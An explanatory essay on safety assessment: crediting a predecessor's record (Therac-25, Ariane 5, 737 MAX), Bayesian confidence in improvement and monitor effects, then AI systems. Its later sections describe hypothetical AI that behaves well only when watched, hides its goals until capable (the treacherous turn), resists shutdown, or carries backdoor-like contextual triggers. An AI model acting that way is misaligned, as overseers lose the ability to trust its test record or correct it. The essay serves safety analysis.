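The Therac-25 estimate assumes 20 machine-years of use by January 1987, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. This gives 100,000 treatments, and the estimate assumes that half took place before the first known overdose. The Ariane 4 estimate counts 116 flights of about an hour each and assumes that the guidance unit worked every time. The table compares these figures with the 300,000 hours that IEC 61508 requires for its lowest safety level, and includes the upper limits on the failure rate given by the rule of three.

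| | Therac-25 before the first known overdose | Ariane 4 guidance unit |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed clean record | 50,000 treatments | 116 flights |
| Hours credited | 50,000 | 116 |
| Share of the required hours | 1/6 | 1/2,600 |
| Highest failure probability at 95% confidence | 1 in 17,000 treatments | 1 in 39 flights |

Both estimates are generous. Crediting an hour for each treatment implies that the machines ran for twenty hours a day. If they ran for eight hours a day, the Therac-25's clean record would be 20,000 hours, a fifteenth of the requirement. The Ariane 4 total includes flights up to 2003, so the record was shorter when Ariane 5 first flew in 1996.

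The Therac-25 went on to have six known accidents in roughly 100,000 treatments, which is also about 1 in 17,000. So its record before the first overdose did not rule out the accident rate over its whole period of use.

The risk may also have been rising. If it had been constant, the chance of all six accidents falling in the second half of those treatments would have been only 1 in 64. This is weak evidence because the exposure figures are guesses, but a rise would make sense for a fault that depended on fast typing, since operators type faster with practice. The machine would then have become more dangerous without any change to its software.

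Ariane 4's successful flights were no evidence that the software could cope with Ariane 5's trajectory, because Ariane 4's trajectory could not produce a value above the limit. The software would have worked on Ariane 4 whether or not it could cope with Ariane 5, so each successful flight had a likelihood ratio of 1. The shortage of hours was a lesser problem, since the faulty program ran for only about 40 seconds after each lift-off and 116 flights would have given it about 77 minutes of relevant exposure, but a thousand more flights would not have helped. An assessor can sometimes give a successor partial credit for its predecessor's record, but only if there is some reason to believe that the successor is at least as safe.

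### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that US regulators first approved in 1967. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

Under American rules, a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the applicable standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, is the fullest assessment of how this worked for the MAX. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for discrete changes but not for interactions between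 changes. Still, building on approved designs is not reckless in itself. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, credited FAA certification with a major role in an excellent safety record, which worldwide was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

The MAX had new engines and a new software function called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft feel the same to pilots as the previous generation, the 737 NG, according to Fortune (2020). In both crashes, a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) failed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

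Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them. But the sensors did affect MCAS. On the NG, a false reading could give the crew misleading information. On the MAX, it could also make MCAS move the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. A sensor's failures could therefore be far more dangerous even if it was as reliable as before. The panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

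MCAS also had a misleading precedent. Boeing's engineers did not see it as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version with settings only for high speeds. During flight tests of the MAX, Boeing added settings for low speeds, but it did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speeds the critical case. The tanker's record was evidence only about the earlier, milder version. Hart wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one.

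Boeing also relied on old assumptions about pilots. It assumed that a crew would correct the aircraft's trim each time MCAS activated, so repeated activations would be no worse than one. There was already evidence against this. The House Transportation Committee majority staff's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic".

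Another assumption was that MAX pilots would have experience with the NG. Boeing used the similarity of the two aircraft to argue for exceptions from current standards, saying that differences between them might confuse pilots. But Air Canada, for example, had bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had moved to the MAX without ever flying the NG.

Boeing had a financial interest in this similarity because airlines would save money if their pilots needed little new training. In 2013 an employee summarised a meeting where colleagues worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided that outside the company they would describe it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly described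 it to regulators and customers as new. The committee replied that the issue was how Boeing had presented the information, and the international panel found that the FAA had received it in fragments that made the implications hard to see. An assessor who gives a new machine credit for resembling an old one should therefore check the resemblance independently, especially when the manufacturer benefits from it.

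After the first crash, the FAA ordered a revision to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure for when the control surface on the tail moved on its own. The procedure again depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding in time, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA appointed independent experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS. Their conclusions are in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). According to a return-to-service report available from Britain's CAA, investigators began with MCAS but soon extended their review to the entire flight control system, including parts that had played no role in the crashes.

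## How much of a predecessor's record can be credited to an improved successor?

Some regulators already approve new systems on the grounds that they are no worse than existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers in several industries reason this way, but that nobody seemed to have worked out what this reasoning implies about the chance of failure.

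The rules for "proven in use" claims in IEC 61508 are much stricter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider them too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. How much less is hard to say, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, points out that guidelines on "proven in use" arguments do not specify it, which encourages overconfidence.

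### The two-system model

A group at City, University of London, has studied the problem with a model of two systems. The old system, A, has worked nA times without a failure, and its replacement, B, has worked nB times without one. Their failure probabilities, pA and pB, are unknown. The assessor wants confidence that pB is at most a required bound, pr.

To connect A's record to B, the assessor needs a belief about how pA and pB are related. The simplest is the confidence in improvement, φ, the probability that pB is no higher than pA. The model also uses ε, the failure probability the engineers were aiming for, which is a stricter bound than pr. The parameter θ is the assessor's confidence, before anyone has used the system, that the engineers achieved ε.

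Salako and colleagues give the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The required bound pr is one failure in 10,000 uses, and the engineers' goal ε is one in a million. Such software is usually custom-built for one plant, and its replacement has to do the same job in the same place, so A and B are more directly comparable than usual.

An older approach, associated with Littlewood and Wright's *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, uses the records of earlier products to assess a new one. It treats the old and new systems as draws from the same development process, so a good record for past products suggests that the process is good. Littlewood and colleagues see two difficulties. The assessor needs a full prior for the quality of the process, which is hard to justify, and the products have to be similar enough to count as draws from one process.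 The two-system model needs only a few stated beliefs, and uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the least favourable answer consistent with them.

If nobody has tested the successor, B, the worst-case estimate of its chance of failure can be very high. Suppose the assessor knows that the predecessor, A, fails once in 1,000 uses and is 90% confident that B is no worse. If B is worse, it could fail every time. The chance that B fails on its first use could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, which is a hundred times the figure for A.

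A little testing removes most of this pessimism. In the next table, the assessor is 99% confident that A fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% confident that B is no worse than A. The last column also assumes 50% confidence that A contains no faults.

| Clean uses of B | Highest chance that B fails on the next use | The same, if A may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
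| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

In the middle column, the chance never falls below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, however long B runs without failing. This is because "at most 1 in 1,000" for A and "no worse" for B are both still true if A and B are each exactly that bad. To support a stronger claim about B, the assessor needs some reason to believe that A is much better than 1 in 1,000.

### Why A's reliability is a poor prior for B

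A's long record gives an assessor a probability distribution for pA. Littlewood and colleagues proved that using this distribution as the prior for pB is too optimistic once B starts to build up a clean record of its own, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A.

A small example shows why. Suppose A is equally likely to be good, failing once in 10,000 uses, or terrible, failing once in 10. B is certainly no worse than A, and it has worked 100 times without a failure. Under the shortcut, B is also either good or terrible. A terrible system has almost no chance of surviving 100 uses, so B is almost certainly good, and its chance of failing on the next use is about 1 in 9,700.

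But B might be good if A is good, and mediocre, failing once in 100 uses, if A is terrible. This B is never worse than the B in the shortcut and is sometimes ten times better. A mediocre system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure, so the clean run does not rule it out. After that run, the probability that B is mediocre is still 27%, and the chance that it fails on the next use is about 1 in 360.

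A better system can therefore justify a worse forecast. Before anyone uses B, the shortcut is cautious, because B's average failure probability cannot be higher than A's. Once B has a clean record, the most worrying possibility is that B is bad enough to matter but good enough not to have failed yet. The shortcut gives this possibility too little weight because it assumes that B is as bad as A whenever A is very bad.

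The error can grow as B's record gets longer. In one numerical example from Littlewood and colleagues, A's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000 and B is certainly no worse. After 100,000 uses of B without a failure, the worst-case chance of a failure on the next use is 2.6 in 100,000, about three times what the shortcut gives.

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to conditions believed to be no harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong.

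### How good news about A can lower confidence in B

Assessors are rarely certain that B is no worse than A, and without that certainty, a long record for A can eventually count against B. Suppose the assessor in the reactor example is 90% confident that A meets the engineers' goal (θ = 0.9), 90% confident that B is no worse than A (φ = 0.9), and has no other beliefs. The least favourable prior then contains three possibilities.

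| Possibility | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| A and B both fail once in a million uses | 80% |
| A and B both fail slightly more than once in 10,000 uses | 10% |
| A practically never fails, but B fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses | 10% |

This prior fits both beliefs. A meets the goal in the top and bottom rows, and B is no worse than A in the top two rows. Each pair of rows adds up to 90%. B meets the required bound only in the top row. If nobody has used B yet, the formula in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the confidence in B as A's record grows.

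| Clean uses of A | Lowest confidence that B meets the required bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 50,000 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% |
| 5,000,000 | 5% |

At first, A's record rules out the possibility that both systems are bad, which raises confidence in B. After that, only the top and bottom rows of the prior remain plausible. A system that fails once in a million uses has less than a 1% chance of getting through five million without a failure, while one that practically never fails is almost certain to do so. The record therefore makes the bottom row more likely, in which A is nearly perfect and B is inadequate.

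The same effect appears in the driverless-car example, where an assessor who was 90% confident in the design needed 69 million miles without a death. Suppose the company updates the car after driving that distance. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If φ, the probability that it is no worse, is 0.99, it needs about 19 million. If φ is 0.8, it needs more than 170 million, far more than the old version needed without a predecessor, because the assessor was 90% confident in the old design but gives the new version only an 80% chance of being as good as the old.

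A method that guarantees a minimum has to allow for any prior that the assessor's statements don't rule out. One such prior amounts to believing "if A turns out to be extremely good, then B must be inadequate". Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it, since experience rarely supports such a belief. They suggest that assessors who get an absurd worst case should go back to their evidence and check whether they made a mistake or left out something they know.

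A milder version of the belief can be reasonable. Suppose a zoo replaces a retiring keeper with a graduate of a better training course. If the director picked one graduate of each course at random, the one from the better course would usually be at least as safe. But that comparison is about the courses in general. The longer the retiring keeper's clean record, the more likely it is that this keeper was exceptional, and the less likely it is that the replacement will be as good.

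### Unconditional improvement

Now suppose the zoo keeps the same keeper and adds a second locked gate. The gate helps if the keeper is careless and does no harm if the keeper is superb. The director can therefore believe that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one without knowing how good the old one was.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this *unconditional improvement*. It means that B is no worse than A with probability φ whatever the true value of pA. In symbols, for every range of values I that pA might fall in:

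P(pB ≤ pA | pA is in I) = φ

The weaker assumption requires a confidence of φ in improvement only on average over all values of pA, so the cases where B is worse can all be ones where A is very good. Under unconditional improvement, those cases must make up the same share at every value of pA, so learning that A is very good leaves the confidence in improvement at φ. Salako and colleagues had earlier required the condition only for three broad ranges of pA, and a long enough record for A still lowered confidence in B. When the condition holds at every value of pA, the lowest confidence in B rises steadily as A's record grows.

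It rises only to a ceiling, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues derived in a theorem. As nA grows without limit, the lowest confidence that pB is at most pr approaches:

φ(1 − ε)^nB / [φ(1 − ε)^nB + (1 − φ)(1 − pr)^nB]

In the proof, the probability shifts towards the lowest values of pA that the prior allows as A's clean record grows. At least some of these values are no higher than the engineers' goal, ε, because the assessor has some confidence that A meets it. At the lowest values, B has probability φ of being no worse than A. As in the calculation for a single driverless car, the least favourable prior puts a good B exactly at ε and a bad B just above the required bound.

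This leaves only two possibilities, and the formula is Bayes' rule applied to them. The prior odds that B is adequate are φ to 1 − φ, and each clean use of B multiplies those odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − pr).

The table shows this calculation for the reactor software, with φ = 0.9, ε = 1 in a million and pr = 1 in 10,000. For comparison, the last column shows the result if the assessor ignores A and is 50% confident that B meets the engineers' goal.

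| Clean uses of B | Lowest confidence in B, given an unlimited clean record for A | Lowest confidence in B, ignoring A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 99.4% | 95% |

If B has never been used, the formula reduces to φ. A's record alone therefore cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above φ, even if A has worked a billion times, because evidence that A is excellent does not show that the change was an improvement.

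The comparison also lets us express A's record as an equivalent number of clean uses of B. An unlimited record for A raises the starting odds in B's favour from even to 9 to 1. About 22,000 clean uses of B would raise the odds by the same factor, so that is the most A's record can count for in this example. If φ were 0.99, the maximum would be about 46,000. The credit depends on how far φ exceeds the confidence the assessor would have had in B without A's record, and it is zero if the two are equal.

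B's own record eventually makes A's unimportant, since both columns approach 100%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about the chance that a system will get through a long period without an accident. They found that evidence from before a change can help substantially, especially while there is little experience after it, and that how much it helps depends on how strong the case for improvement is.

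In theory, A's record could make testing B unnecessary. If a regulator required 95% confidence and φ were 0.97, a long enough record for A would be sufficient. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote. The decision would then depend heavily on φ, and an assessor who had overestimated it would have no test results to correct the mistake.

### What could justify φ?

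Adding an independent safeguard is one of the best reasons for a high φ. Suppose engineers keep the old reactor software (A) and add a separate monitor that can also shut the reactor down. The new arrangement (B) fails to shut down only if both the old software and the monitor fail. Every dangerous failure of B is therefore also a failure of A, so pB cannot be higher than pA, whatever their values. However, an added safeguard occasionally makes a system less safe, for example if it is connected incorrectly. Salako and colleagues would base 1 − φ, the remaining doubt, on how often this has happened in the past.

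The makers of the Therac-25 removed safeguards when they left out some of the older machines' hardware interlocks. If nothing else had changed, the new machine would have allowed every overdose that the old design allowed, as well as those that the interlocks had prevented. Safety cannot improve when engineers only remove a safeguard, by the same logic that guarantees improvement when they add one.

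Fixing a known fault also improves a system, however reliable it was before, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a deliberately low value of φ for repairs, since programmers' repairs are more likely to help than harm. At that value, the theorem's ceiling is only 50% before anyone uses B, so A's record helps little.

Replacing a part with a more reliable one can make the whole system less reliable. The new part may meet its written specification better than the old one did, but the specification may misdescribe what the rest of the system needs.

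If B is a new design built by better methods, history may show that such designs are usually no worse than older ones. As with the graduate of the better training course, this supports only the weaker assumption, because A may have been an unusually good product of the old methods, or B may be an unusually bad product of the new ones.

A harder test can also justify confidence in easier use. Suppose a car is most likely to fail in the rain, and engineers test it in the rain far more often than its owners will drive in it. If the rain in the tests is like the rain on the road, the car should fail less often in use than it did in the tests. The engineers could still be wrong about which conditions are hard for the car, so φ is again below 1.

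These arguments concern particular changes and are hard to turn into numbers. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone stating this confidence as a number, although people in industry often rely on it informally. An assessor can still use the formula to see how large φ would have to be. For example, to rely on A's record for 99% confidence in an untested B, an assessor has to defend the claim that at most one in a hundred changes like this one makes things worse.

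The arguments also apply only to changes meant to improve safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that engineers may change a driverless car to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer. A director who replaces a leopard with a tiger because visitors prefer tigers has no comparable reason for a high φ.

### When a safer part makes the whole less safe

A change that makes one part of a system safer can make the whole system more dangerous. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this with a simulated car. The controller, a trained neural network, drove the car. A separate safety monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and could brake in an emergency. The monitor did not learn or otherwise change.

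The researchers saved the controller at five stages in its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The controller first drove alone until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This let them identify exactly which of the controller's crashes the monitor would have prevented.

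The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
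| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version was safer than the second when it drove alone but crashed more often when it drove with the monitor. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor.

In that row, the second version would have crashed 69 times over 100 km on its own, and the monitor would have prevented about 52 of those crashes, leaving 17. The fifth version would have crashed 51 times, but the monitor would have prevented only about 31, leaving 20. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor was good at preventing, and the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent.

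An assessor who measured the monitor once and assumed it would work equally well with later controllers would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version of the controller with the monitor, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

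The study does not show how often this happens in practice. The simulated cars crashed every kilometre or two when the controller drove alone, which let the researchers collect many crashes quickly. Training did help over a longer span, since the car with the monitor was safer with the fifth version of the controller than with the first at every level of traffic. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, so a safety argument cannot simply assume that it won't.

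The result means that, for φ, adding a monitor to a controller is very different from improving a controller that already has one. Adding a monitor leaves the controller's mistakes as they were and catches some of them. Retraining the controller changes its mistakes, so the new system's failures are no longer a subset of the old one's. Being highly confident that the new controller is safer on its own therefore does not justify the same confidence about the car.

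### If the system reacts to being watched

The two-system model assumes that each system's failure probability is the same while people are collecting evidence and afterwards. Reactor software cannot detect whether an engineer is watching, but an AI system might be able to. If the AI system's good behaviour is strategic, its failure probability under observation is weak evidence of its failure probability when unobserved.

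If B never fails while someone is watching, it will pass every test whether or not it meets the required bound in ordinary use. In the theorem's formula, (1 − ε)^nB and (1 − pr)^nB must then both be replaced by 1, and the result is φ no matter how many tests B passes. If B recognises 99 tests out of 100 and behaves in the rest as it does in ordinary use, 30,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 300 that B doesn't recognise. For the reactor figures, the lowest confidence would then be 90.3% instead of 99.4%.

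The ceiling on confidence in B is φ only because a very long record shows that A is excellent. If A also behaved well only while watched, its record would have been clean whatever A was like. The record would then show nothing about A, and confidence in B would stay at whatever it was before anyone considered A.

The case for an added safeguard also weakens. It assumes that A keeps making the same mistakes after engineers add the monitor, so the monitor can only reduce them. But a system that responds to the monitor may replace the mistakes that the monitor catches with others that it misses, even without any intention to deceive. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would make the monitor even less effective, and leave the question to future work.

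Past experience is a poor guide to φ here as well. The historical frequencies that Salako and colleagues recommend would come mostly from changes to software and equipment that could not distinguish a test from ordinary use. Those frequencies show how often engineers accidentally make a system worse, but not how often a change makes a system better at recognising when someone is checking it.

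## Why might good behaviour end when an AI system becomes more capable?

Engineers who replace a working system usually worry that they have made a mistake. With AI, there is also the worry that greater capability could itself end good behaviour. In that case φ, the confidence in improvement, should be lower for a more capable successor, even if its predecessor had a perfect record.

Four arguments support this worry. They concern *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Only some of them depend on the system *scheming*, which means behaving well strategically while hiding its own goals.

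### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a good record could mislead a whole industry. In his scenario, driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter machines, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a far more general AI and tests it in a closed environment. Its behaviour there also improves as it gets smarter, so the group lets it out.

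In what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, a weak AI cooperates better as it gets smarter, then stops cooperating once it is strong enough to pursue its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on a forum for AI safety researchers, describes two capability thresholds behind this. Past one, a system can take what it wants by force instead of cooperating to get it, and past the other, it can resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. Below both thresholds, cooperation is a sensible policy for a system with almost any goals, so it is weak evidence about which goals the system has.

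A system that cooperates for this reason is scheming, but Bostrom also describes a case in which the AI doesn't plan to deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do so is to give helpful answers and earn money, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It would need to hide this idea only if it thought of it before it was powerful enough to carry it out.

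He adds that an AI might not even need a clean record. If it expected engineers to replace it with a system that had similar goals, it could malfunction in a reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, believe they had learned something, and trust the next system more. This is a less immediate concern than the other two versions because the AI would have to predict what the engineers would conclude.

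### Capabilities that outrun alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects that when an AI becomes able to work well far outside its training conditions, its abilities will carry over to the new conditions but its alignment will fail. This claim does not depend on scheming.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish to leave descendants, a goal they could not have reasoned about. In the conditions that shaped them, those drives were enough to make them reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the old drives instead of making reproduction their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving.

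Soares thinks the difference arises because many kinds of task teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning. A false belief causes trouble whatever a system is trying to do, so training tends to correct it. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that is slightly different from the intended one. A system can reason well about how to achieve the wrong thing, and it may work out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal.

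Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its models to follow instructions in video games, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. At this stage the models are not pretending. The training to accept shutdown fails only after a jump in ability, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The system might then have a reason to deceive people for the first time.

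Soares acknowledges that he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. Evolution is also a single case, and people interpret it differently. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay, points out that most people still want children, and usually want their own instead of a sperm donor's. On this reading, much of what evolution selected for has survived the change in conditions. The essay also gives the example of models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English, which follow them in other languages and in programming too.

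*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. Soares accepts that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and change the training.

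### The gap between before and after

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both long worked on AI risk, set out a third argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period before AI systems are powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the period after, when they could do so if they preferred to. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

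Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator, so you make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. The trial doesn't show what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out.

Developers could test an AI by trying to fool it into believing that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests only systems that are easy enough to fool. A system that has only read that an escape route exists differs from one that has built a real escape route and understands it in detail. To predict the second system's behaviour from tests on the first, developers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody can safely test that theory on a system that really could take over.

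Even an excellent theory can fail in this way. Newton's mechanics had made an enormous number of correct predictions, and a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs of trouble. Anyone who used the theory to plan a journey at close to the speed of light would still have failed, but a regulator who refused permission because of that discrepancy would have looked absurd.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares using an AI system's past behaviour to predict how it will act when more capable to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by lending people ten dollars. He also discusses Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted.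 Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they could not test it for eleven months without gravity. They also understood the physics of the probe far better than anyone understands the internal workings of an AI model.

This argument is about what a test can show, so it applies whether or not the system is scheming. *Context disaster* makes the point statistically, saying that random draws from one barrel support guarantees about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. The second barrel may still hold much the same contents. One participant in an online debate about the book remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The old record is therefore not a direct test of the new conditions, but how much the differences matter remains an open question.

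### Options that training never covered

A simpler argument assumes no hidden plan or sudden jump in ability. Developers reward an AI for choosing well among the options it has, but new abilities give it options that nobody has rewarded or punished. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* states this argument before disputing its conclusion. An AI trained to be helpful might one day be able to replace people with puppets that praise its helpfulness. No training example could have taught it not to do this, because it lacked the ability during training.

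The tiger that can force a door and Ariane 5 are both cases of the same kind. Ariane 5's software received a number that Ariane 4 could never have produced. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that he expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they can do, including deceiving people, then widens sharply.

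Tests can miss bad behaviour for a similar reason even when a model gains no new abilities. X-Risk Daily's *AI safety mitigations can hide dangerous behaviour behind contextual triggers, study finds* (2026) describes research on models that had learned to misbehave from unsafe training data. Three common remedies made the models look safe in standard tests, but the bad behaviour came back when a prompt contained certain cues. This could happen without the models intending it, because the remedies had changed their behaviour in the situations the tests covered and left it intact elsewhere.

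### What 10,000 clean tasks can show

These arguments imply that some dangerous models would have the same record as safe ones. Suppose an assessor considers three hypotheses about a model:

- It is *sound* and will not cause an incident (prior 0.6).
- It is *careless* and causes an incident once in 1,000 tasks (prior 0.3).
- It is *waiting*, and will cause serious harm once it has an opportunity that it has not had so far (prior 0.1).

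A model can be waiting in this sense without scheming. The AI that pleases its sponsor is waiting until it thinks of the electrodes, and OpenMind's models are waiting until their abilities jump.

A careless model with a 0.1% chance of an incident on each task has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of completing 10,000 tasks without one. A sound model is certain to do so, and so is a model that is waiting until it is more capable to misbehave. By Bayes' rule, a clean record is therefore strong evidence against carelessness but doesn't change the odds of a sound model relative to a waiting one.

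| Clean tasks | Sound | Careless | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.002% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 0% | 14% |

A record of a million tasks without incident is good evidence that a model isn't careless, and it lowers the total chance of a bad model from 40% to 14%. But the odds that the model is sound rather than waiting to misbehave until it is more capable stay at 6 to 1, because both kinds of model would produce the same record. The probability that it is waiting rises slightly, from 10% to 14%, because carelessness is now less likely and the probabilities must still add up to 100%.

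The final figure therefore depends on the prior. An assessor who began with 1% on waiting and 69% on sound would end with 1.4% on waiting, while one who began with 40% and 30% would end with 57%. The two could still disagree about whether to trust the same model after watching it do a million tasks.

Critics complain that this view is unfalsifiable, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Soares had already answered a similar complaint. He said that he was naming in advance the successes he would not count as evidence, such as good answers to moral questions, and that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now may get little further warning before it is too late.

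His answer is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it means good behaviour cannot be evidence for his view. Evidence for the 10% has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internals, its training, or the behaviour of similar models.

### Imperfect concealment

The main reply to the example is that a scheming model would not hide perfectly. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, made this case in the long debate that followed his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. To go unnoticed, a series of models would have to hide their intentions every time while still failing at other tasks. AI developers have used similar reasoning to defend the release of new models.

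Suppose a waiting model visibly slips once in 10,000 tasks on average, perhaps by writing down its real reasons or by seizing an opportunity that turns out to be a test. Its chance of completing 10,000 clean tasks falls from 100% to 37%. The odds that the model is sound rather than waiting then rise from 6:1 (86%) to about 16:1 (94%). After 50,000 clean tasks, the probability that it is sound would be 99.9%.

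The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), says that they put their misaligned reasoning in their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They misbehaved openly, and researchers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios. These cases show that some misaligned models often reveal their misalignment, but researchers can describe only the models they have caught, so the cases cannot show how rarely the models best at hiding it would do so.

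Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, expects models to become better at hiding misalignment. Some already try to hide it but do so badly, and models are improving at recognising tests. He also argues that greater ability changes which characters a model can play successfully. A weak model that misbehaves may act like a fictional villain and resort to blackmail, while a stronger one could convincingly play a superintelligent AI, which would be much harder to detect if it were misaligned.

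The next table shows what a lower slip rate does to the calculation.

| Visible slips by a waiting model | Probability of sound after 10,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to bring waiting below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 94% | 28,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 87% | 280,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 86% | 2.8 million |
| Never | 86% | No number is enough |

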